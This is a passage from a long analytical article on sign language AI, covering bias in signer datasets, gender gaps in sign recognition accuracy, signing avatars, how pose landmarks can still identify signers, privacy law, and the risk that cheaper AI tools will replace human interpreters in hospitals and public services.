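Even a dataset of Deaf signers can leave out part of the Deaf community, depending on who is chosen. In the Sem-Lex dataset, "fluent" meant having learned to sign in childhood. Many deaf children of hearing parents learn to sign later or not at all, often because doctors advised against it. Late learners make up a large part of the Deaf community, and their grammar can differ from that of people who signed from birth. A tool that works only for early signers would fail people who have already had less access to language.

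Regional and racial variation can disappear in the same way. ASL has a distinct Canadian dialect. Black ASL, another dialect, developed largely in segregated schools, and researchers have documented its differences since 1965. The Sem-Lex team tried to recruit signers of different races, but they discarded any sign that wasn't on a list fixed in advance, and ASL dictionaries have historically favoured the signing of white people. The data could therefore include Black signers but leave out signs they use at home. Another dataset, ASL Citizen, asked people to copy a model signer's version of each sign, which makes the data more consistent but removes much of the same variation.

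Handedness is easier to deal with. About one signer in ten is left-handed, and a developer can flip training videos so that right-handed signers appear left-handed. No similar edit can turn a recording of a white interpreter from the Northeast into Black ASL from Alabama. Google DeepMind says it worked on fairness for left-handed signers. One of the five people in FLEURS-ASL is left-handed and signed 145 of its 1,749 sentences. That is enough to reveal a serious failure, but it represents only one person's signing.

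Some of this has improved since the review. In *FSboard*, published the same year, Georg, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) collected more than three million characters of fingerspelling from 147 Deaf signers, who consented and were paid. The signers recorded themselves in various places with the selfie cameras of ordinary phones, which is much closer to how people use Gboard than recording in a studio. Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived the SL2T project, and Deaf partners helped collect its data.

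Interpreted broadcasts and social media videos are still used, though Woll, Bowden and Cormier, who are among the researchers on the British project SignGPT, list them as doubtful material for learning how people really sign. The alternative is a collection that linguists have carefully built and annotated, but this takes so much labour that it is unlikely to supply a model that needs 100,000 hours of data. Google DeepMind's announcement describes its data as covering diverse dialects and levels of skill, but doesn't break the hours down by signers' race, region or the age at which they learned to sign, and it reports no separate scores for these groups.

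### A gap between men and women

*Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani, 2024) contains the most detailed measurements of unequal performance. The researchers tested two models that recognise single signs, as a video dictionary does when somebody signs a word to look it up. They used ASL Citizen, a dataset of 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs from 52 people. One model learned from the video itself, and the other from pose landmarks extracted with MediaPipe Holistic, which SL2T also uses.

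| Model | Correct first guess, men | Correct first guess, women |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 59% |
| Pose landmarks | 68% | 52% |

Recruiting more women would probably not have closed the gap. Women were already 60% of the people in the training data, and when Atwell and colleagues trained a model on women alone, it still did better on men, getting 29% correct compared with 21% for women.

Features of the individual videos predicted accuracy better than gender did, and image quality was the best predictor. The models also did worse when a video was unusually long or short for its sign, and when the person signed unusually fast or slowly. When the right hand moved much more slowly than normal for a sign, the landmark model was right 24% of the time, compared with over 60% at ordinary speeds. That should concern anyone building for older people, learners or people with stiff hands, who may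 sign slowly.

The researchers then tried a remedy called resampling, which changes how often a model trains on each example. They trained the landmark model more often on low-quality videos, which are harder to interpret. Compared with a new baseline, which scored lower than the original model, accuracy rose from 44% to 48% for women and from 62% to 65% for men. The gap shrank only slightly, from 18.3 percentage points to 17.2. Training the model more often on clear videos instead lowered accuracy for both groups.

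The test included only six women and five men, too few to be sure that gender caused the difference in accuracy. Individual signers' scores differed by more than 15 points, so one or two women with poor lighting could account for much of the difference. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found higher accuracy for people with lighter skin, but the skin tone estimates were unreliable. The software that produced them most often classified the colour videos as black and white, and lighting may have affected both the estimates and the sign recognition.

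The study gives a reason to doubt that landmarks make a system fair by removing a person's appearance. The landmark model had the larger gender gap, and it did comparatively worse than the video model on the darkest skin tones. A landmark model relies on other software to find the hand in the picture and place points on it. If that software places the points badly for some people, the translation model gets inaccurate data about what they signed. Google publishes fairness tests for MediaPipe, and SL2T is a much larger model with much more data, so the 2024 figures can't be assumed to apply to it. A test of SL2T with separate scores for different signers could show whether the problem remains.

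Recognition of single signs has improved since then. According to USC Viterbi's *New Language Technologies for American Sign Language* (2025), researchers at the University of Southern California reached 91% accuracy. They may have used different test data, and an overall figure doesn't show whether women still fared worse than men. Atwell and colleagues released the demographic details of ASL Citizen's signers with their paper, so other teams can check their models for the same gap.

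### Signing avatars

Deaf people have long criticised signing avatars for stiff movement and for reducing sign language to a string of hand signs. The motion of current systems is still unconvincing, according to Zhang and colleagues, and facial grammar remains a weak point. A still face can change the meaning of a signed sentence. If the avatar's eyebrows don't move, "Are you allergic to penicillin?" can come out as a statement that the patient is allergic.

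Newer systems generate a moving skeleton or a realistic video of a person instead of the older animated figures. There is little evidence of how Deaf viewers judge the results. For *SignFLIP* (2026), a model that translates in both directions for American and Chinese Sign Language, two professional signers rated the accuracy and movement of 15 samples from one to five. Two people can spot obvious faults, but they can't represent Deaf audiences in two countries. The researchers also used software to translate the generated signing back into text and compared the result with the original. This method is cheap and quick, but the software may accept signing that a Deaf person would find odd or impossible to follow.

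Better-looking avatars could make matters worse for a while, because a lifelike signer looks credible even when its eyebrow movements are wrong, whereas viewers can tell that a jerky cartoon is unreliable. A Deaf viewer who reads English can check the signing against the text if it is on the screen, but one who relies on the avatar because the English is difficult has nothing to check it against, much like a deaf person reading captions of speech.

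Even Signapse, a company that sells generated signing, recommends limits on its use. Its *American Sign Language available now* calls public service announcements, marketing and live media low-risk uses, but says human interpreters should be "a non-negotiable" in legal and healthcare settings. Public announcements aren't always low-risk, however, since some are evacuation orders. RNID, a British charity for deaf people, draws a similar line in *AI and British Sign Language* (2025). It suggests that most signers might accept an avatar for public transport information but perhaps not for a cancer diagnosis. That is RNID's guess, and the charity is planning a public consultation to ask British signers where they would draw the line.

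## What assistive AI reveals about its users

Translation and captioning tools have to record people to work. Sign-to-text needs a camera pointed at the user's face, and a captioning app needs a microphone that picks up everyone nearby. Besides what people said, the recordings can show where they live, who they are with and that one of them is deaf. More accurate translation doesn't reduce this exposure, which is P, the privacy cost, in the reliance rule. P depends on where the data goes and who can use it there.

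### Where the data goes

A Deaf woman might use Google's sign-to-text feature to tell her doctor's office about a pregnancy test. The software analyses hand shapes, facial expressions and body movements, according to Yuan, so the front camera has to film her face and upper body. It also films the room behind her. *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person's face and hands are visible even when the person isn't signing, while a microphone picks up a voice only when somebody speaks.

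The phone can discard the video once it has extracted the pose landmarks, but until then spyware could copy it. The landmarks go to Google's server for translation, so Google could read the message. Encrypting the connection prevents others from reading the landmarks in transit, but not Google, because its server needs them to translate the message. The doctor's office receives only the English text and learns nothing about how the woman looks or moves.

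How a signer's data can be used later depends on what the company keeps. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't say how long Google stores the coordinates and translations, or whether it trains new models on them. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* is more specific about speech. Gboard can save recordings and transcripts on the phone, where the user can delete them. Google may also ask people who dictate to donate short recordings, which it stores and uses to improve speech recognition. Signers need an equally clear explanation, preferably in ASL.

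A company that stores users' data can add it to a training set and share that set with other developers. It can sell the data, or a new owner with different plans can buy the company. Police or a court may order it to hand over records, and where abortion is illegal, a woman's message about her pregnancy could become evidence. Deleting her data protects her better than promising to use it responsibly, because a company can't sell or hand over records it no longer has.

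### What pose landmarks hide and what they keep

Google DeepMind presents landmarks as a way to protect privacy, and they do prevent someone with access to the server from seeing the woman's skin colour, her clothes, the letters on her table or a child playing behind her. But the landmarks have to record what she signed so that the server can translate it, so anyone who obtained them and a good enough translation model could read her message.

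Pose landmarks may also reveal who the signer is. *Evaluating the Immediate Applicability of Pose Estimation for Sign Language Recognition* (Moryossef, Tsochantaridis et al., 2021) described poses of this kind as "person-independent" and "privacy-preserving". Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024) tested this in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*. They retrained only the last layer of a network that recognised 226 Turkish signs from landmarks, so that it identified the signer instead. It named the right person 80.18% of the time, compared with 3.23% for guessing. The rest of the network had learned to distinguish signs rather than people, so software built to identify people might do better.

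Body proportions account for only part of this. In *Person Identification Based on Sign Language Motion* (2020), Bigand, Prigent and Braffort showed deaf viewers the movements of four users of French Sign Language as moving dots. The viewers recognised signers they knew more often than expected by chance. For *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature of the Identity* (2021), Bigand, Prigent and colleagues trained software on five-second recordings of six deaf signers describing pictures. The recordings tracked the head, torso, arms and hands, but not facial features or individual fingers. The software identified the signer in 95.1% of recordings. The researchers then gave all six signers the same size, shape and average posture in the recordings, which left mostly differences in how each person moved, and the software still identified 86.8%.

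Software can also identify people from their movements in groups much larger than six, where the task is harder. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice moving blocks to music. The headset and two hand controllers recorded the position and angle of each player's head and hands. After training on five minutes of movement per person, the software could pick a player out of 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy from 100 seconds of play, and 73.20% from ten seconds. Height and similar measurements can be enough to separate a few hundred players, but in a group this large the software also had to use differences in how people moved.

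*MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) used skeletons, which are the three-dimensional positions of people's joints, recorded from 40 people performing various actions. The table compares its result with the others.

| What the software analysed | People to choose from | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds of French Sign Language | 6 | 95.1% | 16.7% |
| Single Turkish signs | 31 | 80.18% | 3.23% |
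| Recorded actions, not signing | 40 | 75.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 seconds of a virtual reality game | 55,541 | 94.33% | 0.002% |

In all four experiments, the software could identify only people whose movements it had already analysed, not strangers. But many signers post videos of themselves, and anyone could extract landmarks from those for comparison. Conditions also differed from ordinary phone use. Bigand and colleagues recorded their signers with ten motion-capture cameras, and everyone in Nair and colleagues' data was playing the same game. None of these studies tested the coordinates that Google's feature sends, so the risk to its users is unknown.

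If the coordinates reach a server with an account name or device number attached, nobody needs to study the woman's movements to find out who she is. Her movements matter more when a company removes the names and shares the data as anonymous, or when somebody steals it, because the way she signs could then identify her.

### Altering the landmarks

Developers can change the landmarks before sharing them. Moryossef, Sant and Jiang assumed that each recording starts with the signer at rest. For every later frame, they subtracted the signer's resting pose and added somebody else's:

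new pose = signer's pose − signer's resting pose + other person's resting pose

If the signer raises her eyebrows three units, the new figure raises its eyebrows three units from a different starting point, so her question remains a question. But the calculation also preserves how quickly and how far she tends to raise her eyebrows, and it leaves her hands unchanged.

When the researchers substituted an average body, identification fell from 80.18% to 65.34%. Substituting other people's bodies reduced it to 52.20%, still about 16 times the rate for guessing. Sign recognition also fell, from 80.97% on the original poses to 64.48% with the average body and 57.32% with other people's. Training on a mixture of original and altered poses raised that last figure to 76.78%.

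Carr and colleagues' program, MIRAGE, alters each frame as it arrives, so it could in principle work during a live conversation. How well it hides people's identities depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Identification software trained on ordinary skeletons named only 10.36% of people correctly from the altered ones. When the researchers trained the same kind of software on altered skeletons, it got 43.4% right, and their strongest attack reached 49.3%. They conclude that MIRAGE "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". A company that tested its protection only against software trained on ordinary skeletons would greatly overestimate how well it works.

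### Disguising a signer on video

A news programme can protect a hearing witness by blurring the face and altering the voice, but there is no good equivalent for deaf witnesses. Bigand and colleagues mention that Media'Pi!, a French publication with content in sign language, is among the outlets that want tools to let signers give testimony anonymously.

Blurring a signer's face removes grammar, such as the eyebrow movements that mark a question. It can also remove the difference between two words. *FEA-SLT* (2026), a paper on translation that takes account of the face, notes that "revenge" and "reciprocate" have nearly identical hand movements in Chinese Sign Language, and that the signer's expression can distinguish them. If a witness's face is blurred, viewers might mistake her intention to repay someone for a threat.

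The alternatives protect different things, and most of them put some of the meaning at risk.

| Method | What it hides | What may still identify the signer | Meaning at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the face | The face | Hands, body, movement, room | Facial grammar |
| Replacing the face | The person's own face | Hands, body, movement, room | Small facial movements |
| Copying the movements onto an avatar | Face, skin, clothes, room | Movement, choice of signs | Facial expressions, hand shapes |
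| Transcribing the signs and generating new signing | Appearance and movement style | Choice of signs | Whatever the transcription misses |
| Translating on the phone | Everything, from the company's server | The recipient still gets the message | None, unless the phone's model is less accurate |

Face replacement looks promising because it can keep expressions. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva (2026) generate a new face and animate it with the original face's movements. Their system deliberately preserves age, gender and race, which in a small Deaf community could narrow a signer's identity to a handful of people. They tested it on videos of people talking, so the results don't show whether it works when hands pass in front of the face, as they constantly do in signing.

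*Chehre* (2026), a dataset of facial expressions, used a similar technique on 2,400 videos. The synthetic faces' movements had an average similarity of 0.958 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. That is encouraging for grammar, although the average could be high even if some eyebrow movements were missed. A faithful copy also preserves more of the person's own style of moving.

Avatars hide more of the signer's appearance but often lose detail. Moryossef, Sant and Jiang note that cartoon avatars often miss facial expressions and hand shapes. *MMS Player* (2025), which describes an avatar program without facial animation, concludes after a first user study that further studies make no sense until facial animation is added. Even a more realistic avatar, if landmarks drive its movements, hides no more about how a signer moves than the landmarks do.

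Moryossef, Sant and Jiang suggest using software to transcribe the signs and then generate new signing from the transcript, much as typing out a speech removes the speaker's voice. This would remove the signer's rhythm and movements, but a transcription error would make a witness appear to say something they didn't. The choice of signs would also remain, and a regional sign and a story about one particular school may be enough for another Deaf person to guess who is signing. The researchers argue that a signer's identity is present in every utterance, so removing all of it would mean removing the message.

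Processing everything on the phone keeps much of this information from the company. Google's *Android System Intelligence* lists Live Caption, which captions audio and video, among the features that run inside Private Compute Core, a part of Android designed to keep data private. Doing the same for sign translation would keep the message from Google, but phones have less computing power than servers. This already affects landmark extraction. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026) compares eight programs that extract landmarks. Four led to better translations than MediaPipe, but the best two need a lot of computing power.

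### What deaf people in Germany worry about

The people these disguises are for may not want them. For *Toward Inclusive Security and Privacy for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing People*, Mindy Tran, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 DHH people and seven supporters in Germany, including a pastor and a sign language interpreter. Most of the DHH participants knew little about software that disguises signers and had little interest in it. One man rarely used it because he feared it would fail and show his face. Another thought people would still recognise him by his hands or body, which fits the experiments on movement. Others disliked the idea itself, including a young sign language teacher who said, "I stick to my face. That's me."

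Participants worried more about specific ways other people could harm them. One feared that a stranger could download a video of him and use it to impersonate him on a call. Another knew of a deaf public figure whose videos had turned up on a fake website. Some had stopped posting videos or now made video calls only to people they knew.

People who see someone signing in public can also tell that the person is probably deaf. One man avoided signing at night in case it attracted robbers. *Exploring Security and Privacy Needs of d/Deaf Individuals*, a 2024 paper on the same researchers' pilot work, describes a Deaf person who did the same and also kept their hearing status off social media. A hard-of-hearing student sometimes hid his disability because people shouted at him once they knew. Others were proud to be openly deaf. But people often have to disclose their deafness to get an interpreter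 or financial support, which the researchers call "forced intimacy", a term from the disability activist Mia Mingus.

Participants mostly got security advice from people they trusted. One man had learned about strong passwords from his brother, and his daughter told him which emails to block. Many signers found written guides difficult, but participants who preferred spoken language did not. Translating the guides isn't simple. When a supporter tried to explain "computer security", people associated the word "security" with the police. Helpers often knew little about security themselves. Some victims kept quiet out of shame, including one person who told almost nobody about an identity theft for fear of seeming stupid.

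Mindy Tran and colleagues don't say how many participants held each view, because they didn't want to suggest that the numbers applied to deaf people generally. All five researchers were hearing, though the lead author spent almost a year attending a local Deaf community's classes and events before recruiting. The interviews can't establish how common these worries are, but they show that a developer could spend years on a face-swapping tool without addressing what these signers asked for, such as security advice in their own language.

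### Hearing devices and home cameras

Most of the participants used hearing aids or cochlear implants, and few had thought about the security of these devices. Earlier research cited in the study found that an attacker could remotely reprogram some of them to transmit the sounds around the wearer. One participant, an electronic engineer, wasn't concerned because his hearing aids didn't record anything. That may be true of his model, but someone listening live wouldn't need a recording. A student asked what anybody would gain by attacking her hearing aids. An attacker would probably gain very little from most people, and the research shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't show that criminals carry them out.

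Newer devices collect more data in normal use. *Socio-Technical Trust for Multi-Modal Hearing Assistive Technology* (Williams, Azim and colleagues, 2023) discusses hearing aids that add a camera, for example to amplify whoever the wearer is looking at. Such devices can gather sound, location, health information and details of how the wearer uses them. One system can identify the wearer with a microphone inside an earbud. Its inventors intended this as a convenient way to log in, but it would also let a company tell who was wearing the device.

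A home assistant that responds to signing would need a camera in the kitchen or living room. Glasser, Mande and Huenerfauth (2021), in *Understanding Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Users' Interest in Sign-Language Interaction*, interviewed 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing signers and surveyed another 86. Of the survey respondents, 62.8% were interested in such a device, but most wanted to be able to switch off the camera and microphone and cover the lens. Most interviewees first said they would like to wake the device by waving, a normal way to get someone's attention in Deaf culture, but after thinking about false alarms, many preferred to press a button. A button is also more private, because a device woken by waving has to keep its camera on all the time.

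### People whose speech the tool captures

Captioning apps also record people who never chose to use them. Williams and colleagues asked 45 UK adults about this in a pilot survey. About 93% considered their voice part of their identity, and 95% wanted to know if someone had used it and why. Three-quarters weren't sure whether anyone had.

The survey then described Jane, who is almost completely deaf. Her hearing aid can amplify voices five to ten metres away and save transcripts of conversations. About 66% of respondents agreed that Jane had a right to use it whatever they thought about their own privacy. But 73% wanted it to amplify their voice only when they were talking to her, and 64% felt they had a right to know if it was amplifying their voice. Respondents were almost evenly divided on transcription without permission, with 45% uncomfortable and 41% not, a gap of about two people in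 a sample of this size. Two-thirds also worried that the transcript would be wrong.

These people were members of the public, not deaf people, reacting to an imaginary device. Still, most seem to have accepted Jane's need for access while wanting some limits on it. An app could respect both by showing captions without saving them. Hearing people at the next table also overhear conversations, and nobody expects them to ask permission. A saved transcript is different because Jane could search it or forward it months later. If she needs one, for example to remember a doctor's instructions, she can ask the doctor first.

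To ask, however, Jane has to reveal to a stranger that she is deaf. Using the tool can reveal this to companies too. Someone who adds sign-to-text to their keyboard probably signs, and someone who installs a hearing-aid app probably has hearing loss, so a company can infer a disability without reading any messages. One German participant kept his hearing status to himself online because he didn't want companies to pass it on. A feature such as captions reveals less if many hearing people also use it.

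### What the law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who could be identified, even if no name is attached. It therefore covers pose landmarks that a company could reasonably match to a signer, even if the company calls them anonymous. Williams and colleagues recommend that makers of devices such as smart glasses collect only the data they need, assess the risks and build in protection from the start. They also recommend that makers find ways to inform people nearby and get their consent, and let people have their data deleted.

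The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including health data and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Its definition of biometric data includes behaviour as well as physical features, so the way someone signs could qualify. The stricter biometric rules would cover landmarks if a company used them to work out who was signing, but probably not if it used them only for translation. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so they could apply to a record that someone uses a hearing-aid app.

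Bystanders have less privacy protection than users. Williams and colleagues found no specific guidelines on the privacy of people around hearing-aid users. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it generally places no duties on a deaf person who captions a chat with a friend, though it does place duties on a company that processes the speech on its servers.

In the United States, legal protection varies by state. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's hand or face geometry. Facial landmarks might count as such a scan, but the law does not list the way a person moves as a biometric identifier.

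Consent gives limited protection if people don't know what they are agreeing to. In Williams and colleagues' survey, 61% of respondents said they didn't read privacy policies carefully before accepting them. A sign language user who finds the written language hard may not understand the policy even after reading all of it.

### Privacy from the interpreter

Doing without AI doesn't guarantee privacy. A human interpreter at a medical appointment learns everything the patient tells the doctor. Most of the German participants trusted their interpreters to keep what they heard private, but one man said an interpreter had passed on private information about him nine years earlier, and he never hired that interpreter again. News spreads quickly in a small community, and the teacher who didn't want to hide his face said that when something embarrassing gets out, the person has to live among people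 who all know about it.

For a deaf patient who wants to discuss an abortion or an abusive partner, a captioning app run by a distant company may be less of a threat than an interpreter who knows the family or sees the patient's friends at a Deaf club. But the company may keep an exact copy of the conversation, which an interpreter usually only remembers, and one security breach could expose thousands of patients. Blind people in the American survey made a similar distinction. For sensitive material, they mostly preferred AI to a human reader only if the tool neither saved nor shared the images.

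The reliance rule can account for this if P compares the tool with the next best option instead of with perfect privacy. P is then negative when the tool is more private. In the earlier example of a medical visit, the tool's expected gain was 0.95 and its expected loss 2.5, so the patient was better off with the available interpreter. If keeping the conversation from that interpreter is worth 2 units to her, even after allowing for what the company learns, P is −2. The total loss drops to 0.5, which is less than the expected gain, so she should use the tool. But she loses the privacy advantage if she keeps the interpreter in the room to check the captions. She could instead ask for an interpreter from another city to join by video.

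## Replacing human interpreters with AI

A deaf patient can choose between an interpreter and an app only if the hospital offers both. The hospital decides what to pay for, and interpreters cost far more than software. Organisations of deaf people therefore fear that tools offered to supplement interpreters will end up replacing them. They can point to hospitals that now use video interpreters where they might once have used in-person ones. But interpreters are often unavailable, and some deaf people would be glad to need them less.

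### Who saves money and who bears the errors

An institution that replaces an interpreter with software keeps the savings, while the deaf person bears most of the harm from mistranslation. Suppose an interpreter costs a hospital £150 per visit and an app costs £5. In the earlier example of a medical visit, the interpreter was worth 4 units more to the patient than no help, and the app was worth 2.25 units more than no help. The patient therefore loses 1.75 units when the hospital switches to the app. If a unit is worth £100, the hospital saves £145 and the patient loses the equivalent of £175, so together they are £30 worse off.

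Some of that loss may come back to the hospital, for example as compensation. If H is the patient's loss and q is the share of it that the hospital ends up paying, switching saves the hospital money when

cost of interpreter − cost of app > qH

With these invented figures, the hospital gains financially by switching to AI unless it bears more than about 83% of the patient's loss. It will usually bear far less, because patients may never learn that a mistranslation caused their problem, and another department may pay to treat it years later. *Locked out* (Atkinson, 2025), a review for the UK government's British Sign Language (BSL) Advisory Board, cites an estimate by the deaf charity SignHealth that inaccessible health services cost the Treasury at least £80–100 million a year. If that is roughly right, the government as a whole has good reason to pay for interpreters. But a manager who cuts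 a clinic's interpreting budget saves money immediately and may never find out about the later costs.

An extra tool could become the only option in five steps:

1. A hospital buys the tool for occasions when it can't find an interpreter.
2. Staff find it quicker than booking someone, so they also use it when an interpreter is available.
3. Managers notice the fall in bookings and cut the budget.
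4. Interpreters get less work from the hospital and look for it elsewhere.
5. The hospital now has trouble finding interpreters, which seems to justify using the tool.

*BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025), a Cambridge research centre's report on how public bodies buy sign language AI, describes much of this as a self-reinforcing cycle. It traces the cycle to contracts that are written to cut costs and treat AI as a direct substitute for an interpreter. It also warns that too few interpreters may be left to take over when the AI fails.

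There is some evidence, though thin, of early steps towards replacing interpreters with AI. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) reports anecdotes from several European countries of services increasingly telling young deaf adults to rely on speech-to-text software, even for their education, when they had used up their interpreting hours or couldn't find an interpreter. In the UK, *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers* (Foot, June 2026) reports a similar complaint about Access to Work, a government scheme that pays for disabled people's support in their jobs. A campaigner said officials were telling claimants to use chatbots instead of support workers, though the complaint wasn't specifically about interpreters.

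The Access to Work scheme is already limiting what it pays for interpreters. In RNID's *new research highlights widespread failings of access to work* (2026), 37% of BSL users who had renewed their grants said the government had changed their support although their circumstances were the same. Many could no longer pay for essential support such as interpreters. Big Issue's *I cannot see a secure future* describes Tomasz Borys, a deaf council worker in London whose grant reached the scheme's cap. He can't staff the front desk or take phone calls without an interpreter, and he fears losing his job. A funder that is already trying to spend less has an obvious reason to accept AI as a cheap substitute for interpreters, even though AI didn't cause these cuts.

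### The precedent of remote interpreting

In video remote interpreting (VRI), a human interpreter appears on a screen, often a tablet that staff bring to the bedside. Because the interpreter is human, VRI is a better guide to what institutions do when a cheaper form of access becomes available than to how accurately AI will translate.

VRI spread quickly because it was flexible and cost less than bringing an interpreter to the hospital, according to *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users* (Rivas Velarde, Jagoe and Cuculick, 2022). *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care* (Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar, 2019) noted that health care providers had rapidly expanded their use of VRI, but researchers had published little about whether deaf patients were satisfied with it.

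Deaf people objected to video remote interpreting (VRI) in hospitals because the technology was unreliable, it was hard to build trust with a stranger on a screen, and they worried about privacy. Health care providers still came to regard it as acceptable in some medical situations. De Meulder calls this pattern "slippery slope rights", in which deaf communities reject a limited form of access and institutions gradually make it normal.

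Deaf patients continue to complain about video remote interpreting (VRI). In News 12's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026), Sean Gerlis, a deaf man from New York State, describes being given a remote interpreter in an emergency room. Several people were talking at once, and the interpreter couldn't tell who was speaking. Gerlis was also in pain at times. Another deaf man, Robert Russell, said he couldn't use VRI and that it made him feel excluded. He had recently had an in-person interpreter at a local hospital and found it much better.

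An AI interpreter on a tablet would have the same trouble in Gerlis's emergency room, because the difficulty came from hearing the room through one microphone. It might also be worse at detecting when it had lost track of who was speaking. A human interpreter who loses track can stop the doctors and ask who said what.

The same news report also contains evidence against the slippery slope argument. After meetings about the complaints, the hospital network WMCHealth changed its procedures so that patients could request an in-person interpreter. WMCHealth says some of its hospitals use video remote interpreting (VRI) when a patient needs help before the interpreter can arrive. Montefiore Nyack Hospital says it has interpreters on site and uses VRI for emergencies. These are the hospitals' own accounts, but they suggest that organised complaints can lead an institution to restore access to in-person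 interpreters.

VRI can also help in places like Colombia, where the law requires interpreters in health care but hospitals often don't provide them. *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients*, a randomised trial of 210 Deaf patients there, compared VRI with the usual ways of communicating. Patients with VRI rated the doctor's attentiveness and the completeness of the communication more highly, but the two groups gave similar ratings for clarity and for feeling listened to. The trial didn't compare VRI with an interpreter in the room, so it doesn't justify replacing in-person interpreters where hospitals already provide them.

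### Where organisations draw the line

The best-known statement on this subject dates from long before AI could translate signing well. The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) issued it jointly with WASLI, the international association of sign language interpreters. WFD and WASLI (2018) accepted signing avatars for fixed, pre-recorded customer information, such as where to queue in a station or how to check in at a hotel, provided that deaf people had advised on whether the signed sentences were appropriate and that there was no live signing or interaction. They were particularly concerned about using avatars for information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, including news and emergency or political announcements.

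They gave four reasons why avatars couldn't interpret live:

- Many words have no matching sign, so a translation also has to account for grammar, meaning and context.
- Human interpreters prepare, and they adapt the message to their audience.
- Online sign dictionaries were too incomplete to supply an avatar with all the signs it would need.
- Avatars work only from speech to signing, so the deaf person can't reply through them.

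The dictionary argument has weakened most, because newer systems learn from video and don't need a complete list of signs. Sign-to-text has also weakened the objection that communication is one-way, although a deaf person would need a second tool to reply. The points about context and audience still apply, and are more urgent now that Signapse advertises real-time BSL and ASL for video streams, signs and events. A broadcaster can already buy the kind of live signing that worried the two federations.

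WASLI represents interpreters, whose jobs are at risk, which is a reason to read its part in the statement with some care. But the World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) represents deaf people, and it has taken the same position on its own. Its *WFD Position Paper on Accessibility* (2019) describes access through professional interpreters as a right. Its more recent *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* says that deaf people should be able to choose their interpretation services. That paper concerns International Sign, which deaf people from different countries use with each other. The right to choose has little value when no interpreter is available, and the paper acknowledges that there are too few qualified ones.

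The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against AI in principle. It thinks that using AI to translate government and company websites into BSL could be a huge improvement, since organisations rarely pay people to do it. But it worries that government departments, the largest buyers of BSL interpreting, will be sold systems that look cheap but create problems later. It also asks who would be liable for a mistranslation. If a supplier's contract excludes liability and a hospital blames the supplier, the patient may bear the whole loss.

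Hickman and colleagues, like the British Deaf Association, distinguish translation from interpreting. Someone can check a translated web page before it is published, but nobody can check the interpretation of a live conversation in advance. Whether the output can be checked first is a more practical test than whether the stakes are high. Google restricted its sign-to-text tool to low-stakes use, as Glenn reported, but Hickman and colleagues point out that ordering food in a café can be life-threatening for a customer with a severe allergy. De Meulder reports that deaf users interviewed in Europe preferred interpreters for long or two-way communication and were more open to AI for brief, spontaneous encounters that mattered less.

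In the United States, an advisory group of interpreting leaders and advocates surveyed users of ASL interpreting services for the #DeafSafeAI report. The group concluded that automated interpreting needs regulation to be safe and ethical, according to the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* (2024). In its findings, the group gave almost as much weight to the social side of interpreting as to quality, so a more accurate translator would meet only part of the demand.

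The advisory group later became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), which set out to develop standards for technology that gives signers "functional equivalence", meaning access that works as well as hearing people's (CoSET, 2024). In 2026 it moved on to advising buyers. MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* describes checklists for judging whether an automated service is good enough and who is accountable for it. The coalition calls a service "Deaf-safe" if it expands access without causing harmful miscommunication. The same software could pass that test in a hospital that had offered no interpreting but fail it in one that used it to replace an interpreter.

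The European Union of the Deaf published an ethical framework by Filipe Venade in 2025. Hickman and colleagues cite it on the importance of preserving Deaf culture as AI spreads, and on the ways deafness can combine with other grounds for discrimination. In *ASL and AI tools*, linguists at Gallaudet University take a more general approach, borrowing an argument from the linguist Emily Bender, who regards "AI" as a marketing term and prefers to speak of automation. If AI is seen as automation, many existing ethical and legal rules already apply to it. For example, a clinic that automates its interpreting still has to communicate with its patients.

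In *AI and sign language*, Kirby (2025) argues for human interpreters because they are registered and follow a code of conduct, and a deaf person can complain about one who makes a mistake. Kirby sees no such process for AI. In practice, complaining about a human interpreter is also difficult. A member of the BSL Advisory Board told the UK Parliament in September 2025 that deaf people can't use BSL to make complaints or bring legal challenges. A complaint also can't lead to an interpreter being removed from the register if they were never on it.

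### The case for relying less on interpreters

Many deaf people don't get the skilled interpreter that critics compare AI with. Atkinson cites research in which 80% of BSL users had attended appointments where the interpreter they had been told to expect didn't appear. About half hadn't understood their diagnosis, treatment or medication. One patient asked for a female interpreter because of past abuse, and the service sent a man.

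A deaf widow told the review about her husband's final months with motor neurone disease. Before his operation, staff went through consent, anaesthetics and allergies in writing, which he couldn't read. Later, the hospital used unqualified interpreters, including at the appointment where the couple received his diagnosis. The interpreter couldn't follow their signing, and the letter summarising the discussion was full of errors. An AI translator might have made mistakes too, but a hospital that uses unqualified interpreters has no grounds for rejecting AI just because good interpreters are better.

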